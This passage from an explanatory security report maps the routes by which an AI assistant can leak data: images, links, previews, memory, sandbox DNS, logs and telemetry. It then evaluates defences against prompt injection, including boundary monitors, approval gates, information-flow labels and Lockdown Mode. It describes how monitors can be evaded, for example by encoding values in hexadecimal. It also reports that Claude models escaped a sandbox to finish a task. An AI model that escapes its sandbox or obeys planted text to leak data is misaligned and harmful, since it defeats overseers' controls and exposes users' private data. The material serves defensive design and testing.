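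Only two flows leave the model. Tool calls go to the gateway, which passes them to the mail server, the team's messaging app, the fetch and search tools, the memory store and the sandbox. All other text goes to the application, which sends it to the chat pane, the conversation log and the program that summarises old chats. One line separates the company's servers from Ines's laptop and outside services. A second separates the sandbox from the rest, and a third separates this session from later ones.

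The analyst follows each branch until the data stops moving or reaches someone outside the company. People tend to miss channels several steps from the model, such as the path from a failed script through the application to an error-reporting company. In the table, "the context" means everything the model has read in the session.

| Channel | Who or what carries out the effect | What the gateway receives | Data that can reach it | Main control |
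|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an outsider | Mail server | The full call | Anything in the context | Approval that shows recipient and contents |
| Image or diagram in the reply | Ines's browser | Nothing | Anything in the context | Sanitizer and content security policy |
| Link in the reply | Ines and her browser | Nothing | Anything in the context | Links only from an index of sources |
| Advice in the reply | Ines | Nothing | Outsiders' claims, and whatever Ines then passes on | Source labels and an independent check |
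| Text that Ines copies | Ines | Nothing | Anything in the context, in invisible characters | Removal of invisible characters |
| Link preview in team chat | Messaging company's servers | The call that posts the message | Anything in the context | Previews off |
| Message to Ines herself | Her mail or chat program | The call that sends it | Anything in the context | No outside images |
| Page fetch | Website's server | The address | Anything in the context, or a few bits through the choice of page | Known addresses and a limit on fetches |
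| Search query | Search service | The query, unless the vendor runs the search | Anything in the context | Short queries without web addresses |
| Saved memory | A later session | The call that saves it | Private data and outsiders' claims | Source labels and confirmation |
| Automatic summary | A later session | Nothing | The whole conversation | The same rules as for saved memory |
| Connection from the sandbox | Script | The call that starts the script | Anything in the sandbox | No network, or a filtering proxy |
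| Name lookup from the sandbox | DNS resolver | The call that starts the script | Anything in the sandbox | No resolver, or approved names only |
| Generated file | Program that opens or runs it | The call that writes it | Its contents, and data people add later | Inert format, or a check of the finished file |
| Conversation log | Log viewer and staff | Nothing | The whole conversation | Plain-text display and limited access |
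| Gateway log | IT staff | The gateway writes it | Arguments of every call, even refused ones | Redacted arguments |
| Error report | Error-reporting company | Nothing | Values in use when something failed | Fixed error codes |
| Telemetry | Monitoring company | Nothing | Chat titles, tool arguments, counts and timings | A fixed list of fields |
| Streamed reply | Anyone watching the network | Nothing | Lengths and timing of words | Padding or larger chunks |

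Error reports can leak data without an attacker. If a script stops because a salary cell contains a word instead of a number, the error message may quote the cell, and the application may forward the message to an outside company. Sending only a fixed error code prevents this but makes faults harder to diagnose, so the application's operator might keep the full message on its own servers.

Telemetry can contain text that the model wrote, even if the operator has removed the conversation. Many chat products have a model write a title for each chat, and a title such as "Redundancies in the Leeds office" reveals a lot. The monitoring company's contract may entitle it to usage counts but not to that title.

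Ines can reduce the risk in nearly every row by opening the spreadsheet in a session that never reads outsiders' mail or web pages and whose memory contains nothing from them. A stranger's text then can't direct the model while it has access to the spreadsheet. The model can still make mistakes, and Ines can no longer check figures from her mail against the spreadsheet in one request.

### Testing the list

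The company can test the table's predictions by recording what the assistant and the programs around it do. Lee and colleagues put a proxy between each of their coding agents and its model to record the messages. Where an agent didn't allow this, they captured its web traffic. They also ran standard prompts chosen to trigger each tool and watched for changes in settings files and databases. They read the agents' code as well, because a recording shows only the behaviour that a test triggered. For some products, part of the code ran on the vendor's servers, where they couldn't examine it. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes an Agent Control Standard that calls for agents to be inspectable and traceable, which would make such tests easier.

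Ines's company needs to record traffic in several places. A recorder on her laptop captures her browser's requests, and another at the edge of the sandbox captures connections and name lookups. Neither would record the request that fetches a link preview, so the company also needs a test server on the internet that records every request it receives, with its own name server to record lookups.

Testers then plant a different dummy secret, a made-up value that appears nowhere else, in each of the mailbox, the spreadsheet and the memory store. They also give each channel under test its own address on the test server. If the spreadsheet's dummy arrives at the address for images, the testers know where it came from and how it got out. They should decode traffic before searching it, because the model may have encoded the value or split it across several requests. They can also search the logs,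 error reports and telemetry for the same values to test those rows.

Tests with a live model leave some uncertainty because its output varies. If a planted instruction causes no leak in n runs, the highest leak rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs this is 9.5%, so the attack might still work almost one time in ten. A script can test the channel separately from the model by standing in for it and returning a fixed reply with an image, a diagram, a link and a bare web address. Any request that arrives shows what the software does with such text, even if a model would rarely write it.

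Testers can also use the scripted reply with the gateway set to refuse every tool call. They display the reply, end the session so that any summary runs, open the log viewer and start a new chat. If a dummy secret leaves the company or appears in the new chat, it has travelled by a path the gateway doesn't control. The testers then permit one tool at a time and look for effects beyond the one its call describes. For example, permitting run_code would reveal any name lookups its scripts can make.

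A result holds only for the software that the testers used. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it behaves inside different software. The same applies to displays. For example, some ChatGPT apps lacked the website's image check. Taint analysis also has to run again after each change to the program, according to *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026). Testing scripted replies with ten kinds of markup in four apps takes 40 short tests, which software can run before every release. The tests should also run on a schedule, because a messaging company can change its previews without telling agent developers.

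### Why nobody can prove the list complete

Testing can reveal a missing channel by triggering an unexpected request, but it can't prove that the list is complete, because the next test might use a notation, an app or a delay that nobody has tried. Code scanners have the same limit. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) notes that real projects often have undocumented sources and sinks. It proposes having a language model suggest candidates from a project's code history and documentation, which makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

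Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many channels they have missed. Suppose one lists 14 channels and the other 12, with ten on both lists, so they have found 16 in total. If the teams worked independently and every channel was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 14 × 12 / 10 = 16.8, which suggests that about one is missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure channels.

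Even a complete list goes out of date. A team that wants organisation charts in Ines's chat pane might add a diagram library without knowing that it can load pictures from the internet. Because the team hasn't changed any tools or gateway rules, nothing triggers a security review. The company could require a review whenever a release adds a renderer, an outside service or a new place to store text. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers at the company they studied, whose answers included requests for checklists, short training sessions and links to the team's existing task tracker. The team adding the diagram library is more likely to see a rule in the task for adding a library than one in a separate security document.

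### Denying by default and opening named channels

Alternatively, designers can close every channel and then open channels one at a time. Saltzer and Schroeder list this idea among their eight principles as "fail-safe defaults". For network access, PromptArmor advises companies to allow only the domains an agent needs, as narrowly as possible, and deny the rest.

Ines would start with an assistant that displays plain text, keeps no memory and runs code without network access. The company might then allow charts from its own server and searches through one service, and record who approved each channel and which control applies to it. If the diagram library later tried to load an outside picture, the browser would block it, and someone would notice the gap in the chart and ask for the channel to be opened. If channels were open by default, the picture would load without anyone having a reason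 to review the channel.

Blocking channels by default changes what happens when the list is wrong, but designers still need a list. The company has to assess each channel it opens, since a permitted domain can accept uploads from an attacker's account. Each default covers only the traffic that passes through it, so a browser policy has no effect on link previews or false advice. The permitted list will also tend to grow, because people complain immediately about a blocked feature but may never complain about an unnecessary permission. An expiry date on each permission would make someone justify it again.

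Denying by default interferes least with a narrow task such as adding up redundancy payments. A research assistant that reads unfamiliar websites all day needs many exceptions, and each one reopens a channel listed in the table. In both cases, the protection depends on the component that enforces the default, and all traffic must pass through that component.

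## Monitors placed at the system boundary, and what they leave out

Ines's company could run the whole assistant in an isolated environment and put one checking component at the edge of that environment. An email tool, a script and a build command would all have to use the same few exits, so the component could check their effects without knowing which one caused them. *Kairos*, published in October 2026, describes a monitor of this kind.

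### Release, refuse or defer

The agent runs in a small virtual machine with three exits. The file channel leads to the user's working folder and the network channel leads to outside servers. The control channel brings in the user's task and returns the agent's answer. The monitor runs outside the virtual machine and records each operation as an event:

e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

Here ch is the channel, dir is the direction, op is the operation, obj is the file, server or person at the other end, and v is the content. An upload produces the same event whether a tool or a Python script started it. The network channel is a decrypting proxy.

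A gateway that can only allow or refuse has to decide as soon as a request arrives, often with too little information. *Kairos* adds the option of deferring:

1. The monitor refuses an effect that one of the operator's rules forbids.
2. It releases an effect that passes two tests. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, web address or command, must come from a source the operator trusts. The destination must also be cleared for any sensitive data in the effect.
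3. It defers everything else to a "decision oracle", which can be a person or a language model. The oracle receives the user's task, the events so far and the origin of each value.

The agent usually keeps working in the meantime. The monitor applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see. It holds a request that would change something on a server and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The monitor can't defer a request for a web page, because the agent needs the page, so the oracle decides before the monitor sends the request. If the oracle refuses an effect, the monitor discards the staged files and notifies the agent, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context.

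Deferring the decision to keep a file helps when the file's danger appears only when it runs. If Tomas's agent writes the pre-commit hook and then commits inside the virtual machine, the monitor records what the hook tried to send, and the oracle can then decide whether to keep the hook. The oracle must decide by the end of the task, so it would have no such evidence about a hook that does nothing until next week.

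### What the guarantees assume

*Kairos* gives three guarantees, which hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- No refused effect becomes observable from outside.

They depend on three assumptions:

- **The monitored channels are the only ones.** An open DNS resolver, like the one in AgentCore's Sandbox mode, would break this assumption.
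- **The model provider does not collude with the attacker.** The monitor decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it. The upload to an attacker's account in the Claude Cowork attack needed no collusion, and the monitor would release it from any agent that uses Anthropic's models, unless the operator added a check on the account.
- **The host computer and the monitor work correctly and are out of the attacker's reach.** This covers Anderson's requirements that a monitor be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

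The guarantees ensure that the monitor makes the decision, but not that the decision is correct. The monitor recognises a value by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation, so it can match "Ines" to the redundancy list but not 496e6573, the same name in hexadecimal. *Kairos* therefore assumes, when judging which effects to release, that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values, although many of the disclosed attacks encoded the stolen data. A request to the stranger's server would still go to the oracle, because the address doesn't come from a trusted source. But the monitor would release encoded names sent to a service the operator trusts, even if outsiders could read them there.

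The design also does not cover covert channels, escapes from the virtual machine, attacks that make the system unavailable, or harm done by the text of a reply alone.

Commercial products may not keep the whole agent inside the boundary. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic says it then moved the agent's loop outside, along with the connectors that run on the user's computer, some of which have to work with local programs such as databases. The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs, but a monitor at its edge would miss the connectors' effects. Isolation also prevents the customer's security software from inspecting the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards, but this is slower than live monitoring.

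### Results on three benchmarks

*Kairos* reports tests on AgentDojo and two collections derived from it, AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks whose steps the agent can't know in advance. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The tests used GPT-4.1 as the oracle.

| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, monitored | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, monitored |
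|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The last two columns are for tasks without an attack. In strict mode, where the monitor refuses everything it would otherwise defer, attack success on AgentDojo stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. So in this test the fixed policy provided the security, and the oracle let the agent complete more tasks.

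These results don't test the boundary itself, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory and an adapter had to turn each simulated call into an event. The tests measure how well the policy and the oracle judge declared actions, but not whether a script could bypass the monitor. Each configuration ran only once.

The virtual machine itself added little overhead, about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. The oracle's decisions used 17.7% more tokens in normal runs and 33.6% more under attack.

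Holding back an effect disrupts a task more when later steps depend on it. Under attack, the monitored agent completed 37.1% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the attacker's instruction as the user's.

### Approval gates that stopped only one action

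It is difficult to hold back an agent's effects if the same software runs and pauses the agent. *Stop Means Stop* tested the approval features of six frameworks for building agents. Five could ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the work awaiting approval, while other actions from the same step went ahead.

Suppose Ines's assistant decides in one step to email the auditors and cancel Thursday's meeting. The framework pauses to ask her about the email, and she refuses because the whole plan looks wrong. By then the assistant may already have cancelled the meeting.

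*Stop Means Stop* tested live models in LangGraph and found that an action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Of these, 133 were with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. An action took effect during the pause every time a model requested the actions together. In a separate demonstration, a web request reached its server 512 milliseconds before a scripted refusal.

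The 215 runs don't show how often this happens in practice, because the test used three tasks chosen to provoke it. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly took one consequential action at a time. But an attacker can make the combination much more likely. When a support ticket contained an injected refund request, the models issued the refund alongside harmless lookups in 121 of 400 runs, and all 121 refunds went through during the pause.

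The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a program that runs outside the framework. Each tool submits its action to SoundGate and waits for release before carrying it out. SoundGate holds actions that need approval, and refuses duplicates, rejected actions and anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause in either experiment.

SoundGate guarantees that the four rules hold if every tool waits for a release before acting. *Stop Means Stop* proves this for a model of the gate's logic and reports no difference between that model and the working code in 12 million test operations. But the guarantee no longer applies if a developer forgets to connect even one tool, unless the operating system blocks every network destination except SoundGate.

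The network block doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file, passing a message to another program on the same machine, or using memory that another program can read. A second set of operating-system restrictions stopped all three in a test. The operator has to apply these restrictions separately and make exceptions for tools that legitimately write files.

SoundGate adds about a millisecond per action, and it released all 20 legitimate changes in 20 benchmark conversations. Waiting for a person takes far longer. If SoundGate stops working, every action that depends on it stops too.

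### Labels inside the agent

A monitor at the boundary cannot observe what happens between input and output, so it has to infer where a value came from. Information-flow control instead labels data inside the agent and carries the labels along as the agent works. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, do this for language models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

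*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as a system in which one model makes a plan and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted sources such as emails. Ordinary software runs the plan and records the sources of each value and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records for the call's arguments and allows or denies the call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which also labels data by its permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ines and Tomas may read the budget mail, and Ines and the head of personnel may read the redundancy spreadsheet, then

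readers(summary) = {Ines, Tomas} ∩ {Ines, head of personnel} = {Ines}

A policy can then refuse to email the summary to anyone but Ines. A second label records whether data is trusted, and anything that depends on untrusted data becomes untrusted. This rule, applied simply, soon blocks most useful work, because everything the agent does after reading one outside email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such data in variables that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, a second model extracts it in a fixed format.

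With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a simple planner, 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. When Costa and colleagues turned the policies off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

CaMeL's protection reduced task completion much more. In the AgentDojo tests reported in *Kairos*, only 0.2% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed 38.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in these tests, so a product with an approval step might complete more. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL also blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. When the policies were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, so separating CaMeL's two models evidently did little against those attacks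 without the policies.

Labels also miss some effects of untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan runs, which changes what an outsider can observe. CaMeL's software may also leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. If a policy blocks an action and the agent tries again, the pattern of failures can reveal information too. Each leak may be small, as with the choice among permitted web addresses, but an attacker can collect many of them.

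When a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the labels can't separate the instructions the user wanted from those an attacker added. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four systems had trouble with the same few cases, including a payment described in a document, and treats these cases as a general limit of information-flow defences.

### Whether the reply and the memory count as exits

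None of these designs treats the reply as an exit by default, and each covers only some kinds of memory.

| Design | The reply | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | Passes without a decision | Checked if it is a file in the working folder |
| SoundGate | Never submitted | Checked if saving it is a connected tool |
| CaMeL | Checked only if displaying it is a tool | Checked if saving it is a tool |
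| FIDES | Could have a policy, but the design assumes attackers can't observe it | Checked if saving it is a tool |

In FIDES, the planner can take three actions, one of which is to finish with a reply, so a policy could check the reply at that point. But Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries don't directly observe the model's responses, and an image in a chat pane breaks this assumption. A policy that checked only who receives the reply would allow the summary, because Ines may read it. Her browser would send the names to the stranger when it loaded the image. The policy therefore has to count the owner of every outside address in the reply as another recipient. The stranger isn't among the summary's permitted readers, so the software would remove the image.

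*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) shows why a check for unusual behaviour could miss EchoLeak. The paper compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. EchoLeak passes the paper's test for integrity because Copilot places images in its answers anyway. It fails the test for confidentiality because the reference version wouldn't have leaked the user's data through the image's address.

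A boundary monitor could check image requests if the company moved the browser that displays replies into the isolated environment. Ines would view the chat pane through a remote screen session, and each image request would cross the network channel.

*Kairos* gives a memory file the combined labels of everything the agent read before writing it, so a note based on a web comment remains untrusted in later sessions. Memory stored by the model provider gets no such check, because the monitor releases all traffic to the provider. In CaMeL and FIDES, a note keeps this protection only if the memory store saves its labels too. If separate software summarises the chat, none of the tool checks apply.

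### Relying on the model instead

All of these designs require someone to identify the routes by which an agent's output can leave the system. A model that ignored the stranger's paragraph wouldn't need those routes checked, because it wouldn't write the image, the false bank details or the poisoned note. This is a good reason to rely more on the model itself to resist such text, since no monitor described here covers planted advice.

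OpenAI reports that safety training makes the model refuse in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

Published attack rates vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gives later figures for Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

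| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 0% | 0% over 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| The same, with added safeguards | Not reported | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

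1 − (1 − p)^n

This calculation gives 9.5% for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts, and almost 100% for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface after 200. The measured rates are lower, probably because every attempt fails on some test cases while attempts on others soon succeed. An attacker can also spread attempts over many people. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 emails that assistants read would produce about ten successes.

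Newer models don't improve on every measure. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. One benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust in general. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences.

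A model that is robust to injections could still cause harm. When an Anthropic employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the instructions appeared to be the user's own. Anthropic also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. The company concludes that defences in the model aren't enough on their own, but that they have to do more where no outside restriction is available.

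Relying on the model needs no extra prompts or blocked channels, so it disrupts the user's ordinary work least. This approach is harder when the user wants the assistant to act on an email or document, because a model that ignored all instructions in outside text would be useless for that task.

### Removing the exits

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode on the assumption that an injection may succeed, so the mode removes ways for data to leave. It limits ChatGPT to stored web pages and stops it from downloading files for analysis. Users also can't approve network access for code generated in Canvas, so a misleading prompt or approval fatigue can't lead them to reopen that channel. Willison welcomed the design.

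The restrictions also apply to connected apps. On personal accounts, ChatGPT's finance and shopping features are unavailable. In company workspaces, administrators choose the apps, and OpenAI advises them not to enable any action whose result an attacker might see. OpenAI considers even reading from a trusted app a medium risk, because an attacker could steal the private data it supplies.

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of uploaded files or stored pages, so ChatGPT could still repeat the stranger's false account number to Ines. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

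A monitor can also permanently revoke every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol calls this a fence in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, and proves that an injection then leaks nothing that the same plan wouldn't have revealed with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It also assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that private data doesn't affect when the model obeys an injection.

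The fence, the point where the agent gives up its tools, has to come before the first untrusted read. If the agent reads the stranger's email first, an injected call can get through before the tools are gone. With the fence in the right place, Ines's assistant could read and summarise her mail but couldn't send a reply afterwards. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by this measure, so designers have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

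For the fence to protect the redundancy list, it would also have to turn off outside images and links in Ines's chat pane.
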